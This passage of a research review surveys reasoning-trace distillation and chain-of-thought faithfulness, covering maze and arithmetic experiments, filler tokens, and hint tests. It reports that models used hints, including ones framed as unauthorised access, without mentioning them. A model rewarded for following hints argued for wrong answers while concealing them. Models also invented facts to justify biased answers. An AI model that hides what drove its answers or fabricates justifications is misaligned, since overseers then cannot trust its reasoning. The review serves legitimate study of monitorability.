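Chandra and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how closely the training text resembles what the student model would already write. Text is close to a model's distribution if the model assigns it a high probability, which means that the fine-tuning loss is low before training starts. For Gemma-2-2B, the starting loss was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 on Gemma's right-answer traces. If these are averages per token, as such figures normally are, the model gave a typical token a probability of about 42% in the human solutions and 57% in Gemma's traces.

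Such differences add up over a long solution. During training, the student predicts each step from the earlier steps in the example, but at test time it has to continue from its own. Suppose a human solution opens with a clever substitution that the student would never produce. Training on it mostly teaches the student how to continue after the substitution, which is of little use if the student never makes the substitution itself. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) therefore selects traces that are "reachable" as well as correct, meaning that the student might plausibly have written each step. It chooses among several teacher solutions using the student's own probabilities.

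A related problem is that experts write for human readers and leave out reasoning that those readers can supply, as Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*. A model trained to reproduce such a solution has to reach the next step without writing down the missing reasoning.

The paraphrasing experiment directly tested the effect of closeness to the student's distribution. Paraphrasing improved accuracy without changing the logical steps, which suggests that wording alone makes a difference. But it brought the text only slightly closer to that distribution. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each token, fell from 3.996 to 3.873, equivalent to a drop of about 0.03 in the loss per token. The gap between human and model-written text was 0.29. The two measurements may not be fully comparable, but such a small change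 seems unlikely to explain half the advantage of model-written traces in Gemma-2-2B, or the even larger gain in Gemma-2-9B. In the one example that Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase also ends with a standard sentence announcing the answer, which the human solution lacks, so part of the gain might come from such differences in format.

Text close to the student's own output can still be poor training data. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write solutions in which every step was wrong. In one, Gemma calculated the lemons needed for four gallons of lemonade by multiplying by the square root of the number of lemons. The student assigned the wrong solutions about the same probability as Gemma's good ones, with a starting loss of 0.59, but its accuracy fell to 8% after training on them.

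A student model learns little from a trace that it could easily have written. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared traces from 11 teacher models across five students and found that stronger teachers did not always produce better students. The most useful traces contained tokens that had a low probability but still ranked high among the student's options. For example, a student might give a token a probability of only 10%, but give only one other token a higher probability. A score that combined these two properties had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with accuracy after training, where 1 would mean that it put the traces in exactly the right order.

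The best training text depends on the model being trained. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how four reasoning models changed after fine-tuning on the same 1,000 problems with traces. Three had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and their average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose by 2.7 to 5.6 points. The accuracy of the fourth, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, fell from 59.3% to 51.4%. It also wrote about 40% less, so shorter reasoning may have contributed to the drop.

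These findings are mainly about text. A human solution can be unlikely under the model because of its method, phrasing or missing steps, and the loss combines all three in a single number. Poor results from training on human solutions therefore do not mean that human methods are foreign to language models. A student model can also benefit from a solution without adopting the method it describes, as the two ways of printing the same addition illustrate.

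### Using human solutions without copying them

Some researchers now adapt human solutions before training models on them. Mendes and colleagues had models turn expert solutions into detailed traces in the models' own style, then used a second form of training that concentrates on the experts' insights. With fewer than 1,000 solutions, they report gains of up to 31% in how often a model solved a problem at least once in 128 attempts. The experts' ideas were evidently useful once they were in a form the models could learn from.

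*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses reference solutions as hints during reinforcement learning. The model first tries each problem alone. If all its attempts fail, the next round reveals the first part of the reference solution, and later rounds reveal more until the model succeeds. The model writes its own solution using the hint, and training uses that solution only if it scores higher than every unaided attempt. As in STaR, the hint does not appear in the training example. Phan and colleagues report better results than with standard reinforcement learning.

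*Weasel* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that operate websites. Fine-tuning on reasoning from another source sometimes left a model worse than before, so the method keeps the expert's actions and has the model write its own reason for each one. The model already knows the right action when it writes the reason, a practice that *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* warns against. The benefit of familiar wording may outweigh the harm when each reason covers only one action, but the two studies used different tasks, so they can't establish whether it does.

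With all these methods, the student learns from a model's account of what a person did. The account may preserve the person's idea, but its wording and level of detail come from the model.

### The most useful traces were the hardest to read

If developers choose training text only for its effect on accuracy, they may end up with traces that people find hard to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested this with questions about overlapping dates, such as which position a politician held while he was a member of the European Parliament. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on four kinds of trace:

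- full traces from DeepSeek-R1
- summaries of those traces by another model
- explanations written after the answer was known
- short traces generated by a rule, which name the relation between the dates and quote the relevant fact

They also recruited 100 people, in groups of 25, and each group rated five examples of one kind of trace on a scale from 1 to 5. The full R1 traces received the lowest ratings, between 3.3 and 3.5 on questions such as whether the reader could follow each step. The rule-generated traces scored between 4.5 and 4.9. Readers of the R1 traces also rated the task as more mentally demanding, at 4.65 compared with 2.31. But training on the R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in every model except Qwen3-8B, and training on the rule-generated traces gave the lowest.

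How much of the reasoning each trace writes out may explain both results. In the example about the politician, R1 goes through his positions one by one, compares their dates and considers whether party membership counts as a position. The rule-generated trace immediately quotes the fact that he was general secretary of his party from 2018 to 2022. This trace is easy to read, but the student model has to compare all the dates internally before writing that line. The two smallest models were less accurate after training on rule-generated traces than after training on answers alone (52.9% compared with 60.3% for Qwen3-1.7B).

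None of the four kinds of trace came from people, so the experiment does not compare human with machine reasoning. It also covers only one type of question, for which a thorough search through the dates is bound to be tedious to read. The ratings mainly measure legibility. Bhambri and colleagues use the term faithfulness for two of the rating questions, but those ask whether the reasoning has gaps and whether it agrees with the facts provided, which readers can judge from the text alone.

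Bhambri and colleagues recommend using one text to train the model and another to explain its answers to users. The separate explanation would be easier to read, but it could describe the computation behind the answer even less accurately than the trace it replaces.

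## Training on wrong or unrelated steps

If a model learns a method from the steps in its training text, it should do worse when trained on wrong or unrelated steps. Researchers test this by training one model on correct steps and another on steps that are wrong or belong to a different problem, keeping the questions and final answers the same. If both models do equally well, the content of the steps is unlikely to be what helped.

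The test is hard to run on ordinary language because no program can reliably decide whether a long trace in English is valid. The most tightly controlled experiments therefore train small models only on artificial problems with exact rules. One program writes the training steps, and another checks every line the model produces.

### Finding a path through a maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They used the design of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, but their version had about 380 million because the task needs only 944 different tokens. They set the initial parameters randomly, so the networks had no earlier training.

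The steps came from A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm. It keeps an open list of cells to explore next and a closed list of cells it has already explored. For each open cell n, it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the moves still needed. In these mazes, h(n) is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest f(n), moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list, until it reaches the goal.

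Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (2, 5). The neighbour (1, 4) is one move from the start and at least two from the goal, so its f is 3. The neighbour (0, 3) is also one move from the start but at least four from the goal, so its f is 5. A* therefore explores (1, 4) first. The trace records "create 1 4 c1 c2" when (1, 4) joins the open list and "close 1 4 c1 c2" when A* explores it. The trace ends with the path.

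The checking program replays the model's trace line by line. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, closes a cell that was never on the open list, or leads to a different path from the model's answer. It judges the answer separately and counts any legal route to the goal as correct.

For the comparison, Valmeekam and colleagues paired each maze with its own correct path but the A* trace of another maze. A model trained on these swapped traces writes about walls and cells unrelated to the maze it is solving. The table shows the percentage of mazes each model solved and, in brackets, the percentage of those solutions that had a valid trace. The first three kinds of maze consist of corridors without loops, and the last two have loops and open areas. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes of the kind named first in its column heading.

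| Test mazes | Wilson, no traces | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped traces | Random walls, correct traces | Random walls, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 (0) | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 (0) |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 (0) | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 (0) |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 (0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 (0) |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 (0) | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 (0) |
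| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 (0) |

Swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones for the Wilson models and much better for the random-wall models. On Wilson mazes, both kinds of trace worked far better than none. Retraining the random-wall models from different random starting parameters gave similar results. When only some of the traces were swapped, accuracy dipped and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency in the training text matters more than its meaning.

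Another likely reason for the swapped models' advantage is that correct traces are hard to write. Across all five kinds of maze, 36% of the traces from the Wilson model with correct training contained malformed lines, compared with 10% for its swapped counterpart. For the random-wall models, the figures were 31% and 4%. Mistakes in a trace can lower a model's accuracy only if the model relies on the trace. The swapped models' higher accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the models with correct training ignored their traces.

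There is better evidence that these models had not fully learned A*. In a separate experiment, the training mazes needed traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. The model solved 67.8% of new mazes of that difficulty, and 87.9% of those solutions had valid traces. It solved only 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 51.8% of those solutions had valid traces. A* works at any trace length. The Wilson model also solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls between start and goal, which A* solves almost immediately, and it often reached its 32,000-token limit without finishing.

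Valmeekam and colleagues then applied outcome-based reinforcement learning, using 10,000 more mazes of the kind each model had trained on. Every model became more accurate on that kind of maze. The Wilson model with correct training went from 79.9% to 89.6%, and almost all its traces remained valid. The random-wall model went from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying these figures shows that it solved about 46% of mazes with a valid trace before reinforcement learning and 39% afterwards, so all the improvement came from solutions with invalid traces. The swapped models reached 99.5% and 98.5% without writing a single valid trace.

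### Arithmetic that a program can check

A* traces look nothing like human explanations. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on iGSM, a collection of artificial word problems modelled on GSM8K. Tian Ye and colleagues had built iGSM to study how models learn to reason, and concluded that small models trained on it learn to reason and plan. They pointed out that the models could solve longer problems than those in training, that their solutions contained no unnecessary steps, and that their internal numbers held relevant information.

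One iGSM problem states four facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ileums (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ileums.

The question is how many organs there are in each salt marsh. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, as hours do at 12, so 39 becomes 16. Every problem has a dependency graph, which shows the quantities needed to calculate each of the others. The table lists this problem's graph in an order that a solution can follow.

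| Quantity | Depends on | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ileums per manatee | Nothing | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | Ileums per manatee | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | Salivary glands and ileums per manatee | 21 + 18 = 16 |
| Organs per marsh | Manatees per marsh and organs per manatee | 21 × 16 = 14 |

The walruses do not affect the answer, so a minimal solution leaves them out. The number of organs per manatee is not stated, so the model has to infer that it is the sum of the glands and ileums.

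The checking program compares each step with the graph. If the model wrote that the organs per manatee equal the number of manatees plus the number of ileums, the sum would still be 21 + 18, but the program would reject the step for using the wrong quantity. The program does not check how a step combines its quantities, so a few valid traces lead to wrong answers.

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems of up to 23. At 15 operations, the model trained on correct traces answered 98.8% of problems correctly, and 0.5% of its right answers had invalid traces. At 23 operations, it answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of its right answers had invalid traces.

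### What the invalid traces contain

The 31.6% represents 750 right answers. In 366 of them, a reader could find the fault from the trace alone, usually because the trace used an undefined symbol or was malformed in some other way. The other 384 traces looked correct until the program compared them with the problem, and almost all of them had a step that used the wrong quantity.

Most of these mistakes, by coincidence, did not affect the answer. In 234 cases, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or the step gave the same result. In one trace, the model added 7 to an owl's number of cells instead of its number of organs, but both were 0. In another 119 cases, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values, and would be rarer in ordinary arithmetic.

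The right answers therefore do not show that the model worked them out another way. The full counts suggest that the trace and the answer were closely connected. At 23 operations, 94% of the valid traces (1,626 of 1,735) led to a right answer, compared with 32% of the invalid ones (750 of 2,361). Such a large difference would be unlikely if the answer did not depend on the trace, though harder problems could cause errors in both.

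Puduppully and colleagues write that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network, and that they did not measure faithfulness. Their main warning is that someone overseeing a model who finds its traces trustworthy on familiar problems cannot assume the same of unfamiliar ones. Their model was trained only on correct traces and had no incentive to hide anything, yet its traces became less reliable on problems harder than those in training.

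The decline may also depend on the training run. Ye and colleagues reported that 76.8% of their model's solutions to problems with 23 operations were correct at every step, whereas Puduppully and colleagues got 39.7% with the same recipe. Two of their runs differed by about ten percentage points in answer accuracy on these problems, although in both runs 68% of the correct answers had valid traces.

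### Is a solution without wasted steps a sign of planning?

Ye and colleagues took minimal solutions as evidence that the model works out which quantities it needs before it starts writing. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training solutions were minimal too. When they trained a model on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems were minimal, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

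They also changed the question and nothing else in the problem. In training, the question always concerned the last quantity in the chain, so a model could avoid unnecessary steps by always working towards the end. In the manatee problem, a new question might ask only for the salivary glands, which makes the last two steps unnecessary. Among correctly answered problems at 20 operations, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems had more irrelevant facts. The extra steps nearly always belonged to the original question's chain.

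This shows that the model had partly learned a habit of finishing the chain. However, more than 90% of the correctly answered problems still had minimal solutions after the question changed, so the model evidently also took some account of the question. Minimal solutions to the standard questions could not have shown this.

### Swapped and shuffled solutions

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on swapped traces, as in the maze study, and on scrambled traces, which had the tokens of their opening sentences in random order and their later sentences intact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

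| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All sentences scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped traces | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The swapped model could reach a correct answer after writing unrelated steps. Given a question about the bones of a shark, it wrote three lines about canned peas and chicken wings and then correctly answered 11. It scored 82% on problems of the length it had trained on, but many of those were short. It solved almost every problem with up to four operations but only 37% of those with ten. Beyond 15 operations, it did little better than a model that always answers 0, which is right about 15% of the time. The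 model with no trace did slightly better at every level in the table, so the swapped traces did not help here.

Scrambling the first 10% of the sentences barely reduced accuracy, even though none of the resulting traces passed the checker. The content may still have mattered, because the opening sentences usually cover the easiest quantities and scrambling leaves their numbers in place. In one trace, the model wrote a jumble that included the numbers 13 and 22, then used both correctly in the readable sentences that followed. The model may have used the jumble as rough notes, though a person could not read it. Accuracy fell steadily as scrambling destroyed more of the trace.

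### Why the two studies disagree

Training on swapped traces helped with mazes, even unfamiliar kinds, but failed in arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the two studies made their test problems unfamiliar in different ways. The new mazes had different layouts but stayed within the same 30 × 30 grid, while the new arithmetic problems needed more consecutive operations. A network can solve short chains of operations internally but has to output intermediate results for longer ones, and an unrelated trace leaves no room for those results.

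This explanation fits the arithmetic results well. The models with swapped traces and with no trace both solved short problems and failed on long ones, as expected if both had to find the answer internally. The explanation is less certain for the mazes, because Valmeekam and colleagues report the test with longer searches only for correct traces.

The form of the answer may also matter. A maze answer is a path that the model writes one move at a time, whereas an arithmetic answer is a single number. Each move becomes input for the next, so the model can do a long computation while writing the answer. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the maze model without traces also wrote its path move by move and solved only 10% of the Wilson mazes. The swapped traces must also have helped, perhaps by giving the network extra positions at which to compute before writing the path.

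### Training on rows of dots

The transformers in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* needed extra positions, filled with a row of dots, to solve certain tasks. One of these tasks, called 3SUM, gives a list of numbers and asks whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three numbers add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

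One way to solve the problem is to add up every pair and check whether a third number brings it to the required total. Each pair can be checked independently, so a model can check them all at once, one at each dot. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a small model with 34 million parameters scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to guessing, without them. To test whether the model used the dots, the researchers froze most of it and retrained its last attention layer to answer after fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% with about 60% of the original number.

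Half of the model's training examples showed the sums of the pairs in writing, and without those examples the dots gave no benefit. The researchers also tried worked solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, which they consider closer to human reasoning. The model then failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

These results from 2024 showed that a network can do useful computation while writing text that reveals nothing about it, but they also suggested that ordinary human solutions were unlikely to teach it to do this. The second conclusion came from tiny models on an artificial task, and much larger models have since benefited from filler without special training to use it. Dots also cannot replace written results in long serial computations, which may be why unrelated traces failed on the longest arithmetic problems.

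### From small models to large pretrained ones

Training from scratch gives researchers complete control, but it leaves out pretraining, which is the main reason to expect words in a trace to have their ordinary meanings. When a network is trained only on swapped maze traces, nothing in its training data connects the coordinates in a trace with the maze in the question. These experiments therefore show that training can produce useful but meaningless traces, but they don't show that the traces of a large pretrained model are meaningless. Valmeekam and colleagues themselves claim only that traces need not have a meaning people can interpret.

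They also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* steps written in English. The percentages of mazes it solved were quite different from those of the small models:

| Text before the path | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Valmeekam and colleagues see these results as broadly consistent with their main findings, because the model trained on swapped traces was far more accurate than before fine-tuning. But training on the paths alone worked slightly better than training on swapped traces for the corridor mazes and much better for the drunkard's-walk mazes, so the unrelated steps contributed nothing. On depth-first mazes, which tend to have long corridors, correct traces raised accuracy by about 21 points over paths alone,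 and every solution had a valid trace. The content of the steps therefore mattered for this pretrained model, at least on that kind of maze. Valmeekam and colleagues note that the model may have already learned about mazes in pretraining.

In other experiments, pretrained models learned well from faulty traces. Kambhampati and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models in their group's question-answering tests did better after training on incorrect traces with right answers than after training on correct traces. They also cite a distillation study in which a model improved substantially despite many wrong calculations in its training text. Similarly, Chandra and colleagues found that traces with wrong final answers can teach a model more than correct human solutions. The harm from wrong steps probably depends on how much the model needs its steps for the task, and on whether the training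 text still contains enough sound reasoning to learn from.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, studied what happens when reinforcement learning follows training on faulty steps. They changed numbers and operations in the human solutions from GSM8K, carried each error through the later steps, and fine-tuned a pretrained 1-billion-parameter model on the results. A problem counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. The model scored 43.6% when trained on correct solutions and averaged 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. The drop overstates the effect of wrong steps alone, because the average covers several kinds of corruption, and the kind that lowered the score most was correct steps followed by a wrong final answer.

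Outcome-based reinforcement learning then brought the models to about 60%, whether their earlier training text was correct or corrupted. Models fine-tuned on only eight short examples of nonsense, such as "655 + 115 = 26", reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.7% for the model fine-tuned on correct human solutions and 35.0% for one that skipped fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to lay out a solution, and that reinforcement learning developed the reasoning.

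The layout itself affected the scores because the test accepted only answers in an exact format. The model without fine-tuning solved 80.1% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, so its score of 35.0% greatly understated its ability. The experiment still gives a reason to doubt that a pretrained model must copy sound human steps to solve school word problems. However, it covers only one small model and one set of easy problems. It also measures only the answers, so it cannot show whether the steps after reinforcement learning were valid or resembled the human solutions.

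## Tests of whether the answer depends on the written steps

Training experiments show what a model can learn from different traces, but not how a trained model uses the traces it writes. To study that, researchers change the trace or the question and check whether the answer changes, as in altering the carry in the addition example.

### Editing the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tried four such edits in 2023 in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*:

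1. They cut the trace off after some of its sentences and asked for the answer.
2. They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
3. They had a language model reword the beginning of the trace without seeing the question, then let the original model continue.
4. They replaced the whole trace with rows of dots.

The first two edits test whether the answer was already fixed before the model wrote the steps. The third tests whether the exact wording of the steps carries hidden information, and the fourth tests whether the steps help only because the extra tokens allow more computation.

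In one question, 30% of Huhulians, an invented people, own at least one television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It used the altered number even though the question still contained 24%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the nearest option, although 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6%.

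The table shows results for a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. The last two columns give roughly the average share of answers that changed, over all the places where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake.

| Test | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
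| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

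The trace mattered most in algebra, where the model did poorly without one. It made little difference on the easiest science questions, which the model could nearly always answer immediately. On the logic questions, the trace changed many answers but raised accuracy by only about one point, so a trace can influence answers without improving them much.

Rewording the traces barely affected accuracy, which is evidence against the model encoding information in their exact wording. Replacing the traces with dots gave no improvement on any of the tests. Both results are for a model from 2023, and the result for dots no longer holds for the strongest models.

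Larger models depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight tests, writing a trace changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. The same pattern appeared when models added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, and the trace mattered less for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks, but this comparison measured only how often a model gave the same answer with and without a trace.

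### Carrying a computation or explaining an answer

A model's written steps can be part of its computation, like the carried digits in column addition. They can also explain an answer that the model has already reached. Cutting the steps short and checking whether the answer changes helps to distinguish these roles. But a model that gives the same answer without the steps may still have used them when they were available. An explanation written afterwards can also be accurate, just as someone who adds numbers in their head can correctly describe how they did it.

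Inserting a mistake is a more direct test of whether the model uses the text. If the answer changes, the text has influenced it, though not necessarily through the words' ordinary meaning. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the mistaken text, or it may have corrected the mistake, as a careful person would. Lanham and colleagues judged that their procedure produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so some edits may also have failed to introduce a real one. They acknowledge that they could not independently check how the model reached its answers.

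### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Other tests change the question and let the model write its own trace. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that nudged them towards a particular answer and found that the traces justified that answer without mentioning the nudge. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a similar test of the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

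The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, or fake metadata containing an answer. In one case, Claude chose D without the hint and C with it, and its trace did not mention the metadata. When the models used a hint, Claude's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For a more worrying group of hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

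Anthropic also tested whether more outcome-based reinforcement learning would make a model mention more of what influenced its answer. The researchers expected it would, because they thought training on hard mathematics and programming problems would make the model rely more on its trace. The rate of mentioning hints initially rose by 63% in relative terms on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

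In a further experiment, the model was rewarded during training for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in more than half of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often argued that the wrong answer was right. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about what raises the risk of cancer, where a hint points to fish. In its trace, the model argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint.

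A trace that leaves out the hint could still be part of how the model reaches its answer. The hint might lead the model to write arguments for fish, and those arguments might then lead it to choose fish. The hint can also affect the answer directly, because the network can use the question whenever it produces a token. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, says Turpin and colleagues' experiment rules out the simplest picture, in which the question influences the answer only through the trace. The hint tests support this modest conclusion well.

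*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every unmentioned hint as unfaithfulness, because doing so assumes that a model's internal computation can be turned neatly into a step-by-step story. A trace might describe some of the causes correctly and omit others. People leave out causes too, like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings, so omitting a hint is not in itself a sign that a model reasons unlike a human. The omission may still matter a great deal to someone overseeing the model, especially when the hint came from unauthorised access.

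The results also depend on the model and the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that earlier tests found QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, though those tests used only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Newer models may also use fewer hints, which leaves fewer cases to count. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often, and in some settings hardly at all.

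Most hint tests count only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also examines cases where the model kept its correct answer despite a misleading hint, which made up 67% to 76% of the total. Many models did not mention the hint in these cases either. The omission is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness here, because a hint that did not change the answer may not have influenced the model's reasoning.

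### Asking the same question in reverse

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that compare two things in opposite orders, such as whether film X came out later than film Y and whether Y came out later than X. Exactly one question in each pair has the correct answer "yes". They asked 15 models from six developers each question ten times, in separate conversations.

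In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. In the published example, it correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered "yes", but it answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents. Each trace looks plausible on its own, but the first relies on a comparison that the second rejects.

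Arcuschin and colleagues did not count every contradiction. A pair qualified only under three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- Its less accurate answers went in the direction of that bias.

By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 6.54%. Models trained to write long reasoning had much lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. A larger budget raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate slightly. The researchers found that on some questions, it declined to answer for lack of information when the budget was small, but invented reasons to say "yes" or "no" when the budget was larger.

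These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs, including the many where the model knew the answer, while Anthropic's hint test counts only cases where a hint influenced the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% therefore does not show that it would reliably report a bias when it had one.

In many cases, the model changed its facts to suit the answer, such as by giving the same film different release dates in the two conversations. Arcuschin and colleagues think the model often leans towards an answer because of how the question is worded, then builds a justification. They also consider that different wording might lead the model to recall different facts, in which case the trace could faithfully report what it recalled. They argue that the patterns are too systematic for this, and they found signs of the bias in the network's internal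 numbers before the reasoning began, but they call their evidence preliminary.

The researchers also found cases in mathematics where a model's written solution used an illogical step to reach a correct answer, then presented the result as proven. When they showed the model the step separately, it classified the step as illogical. The invalid proof does not show how the model found the answer.

Comparing pairs of questions can only find biases that researchers think to look for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a broader search that varies the circumstances of a decision to see what affects it. The search found more unfaithful traces, and others that omitted important parts of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted from them what the model would do.

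### What readers think the steps do

Even when a model uses its steps, readers may misjudge how it uses them. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) studied traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for GSM8K problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new version clearly differed in meaning, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the removed one. They turned off random sampling so that only the removal could change the result.

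They then gave 80 people 50 multiple-choice questions based on these measurements. Each question marked four sentences, only one of which affected a particular later sentence, and showed how the later sentence would begin without that one. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and the best performers earned a bonus. Participants identified the correct sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time.

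One trace, about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints made no clear difference to this one, although a reader would probably expect it to matter. When "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" was removed, the model began to write what it should find first.

The example suggests that the test measures something narrower than what the answer depends on. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model made a different remark, but it may well have solved the problem in the same way. It could also still read the sprint length in the question. In another example, a problem about a dance class of 20 students, removing "Let me calculate 25% of 16" changed the next calculation from 16 divided by 4 to 16 multiplied by 0.25. Both give 4, so the removal changed the method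 but not the result.

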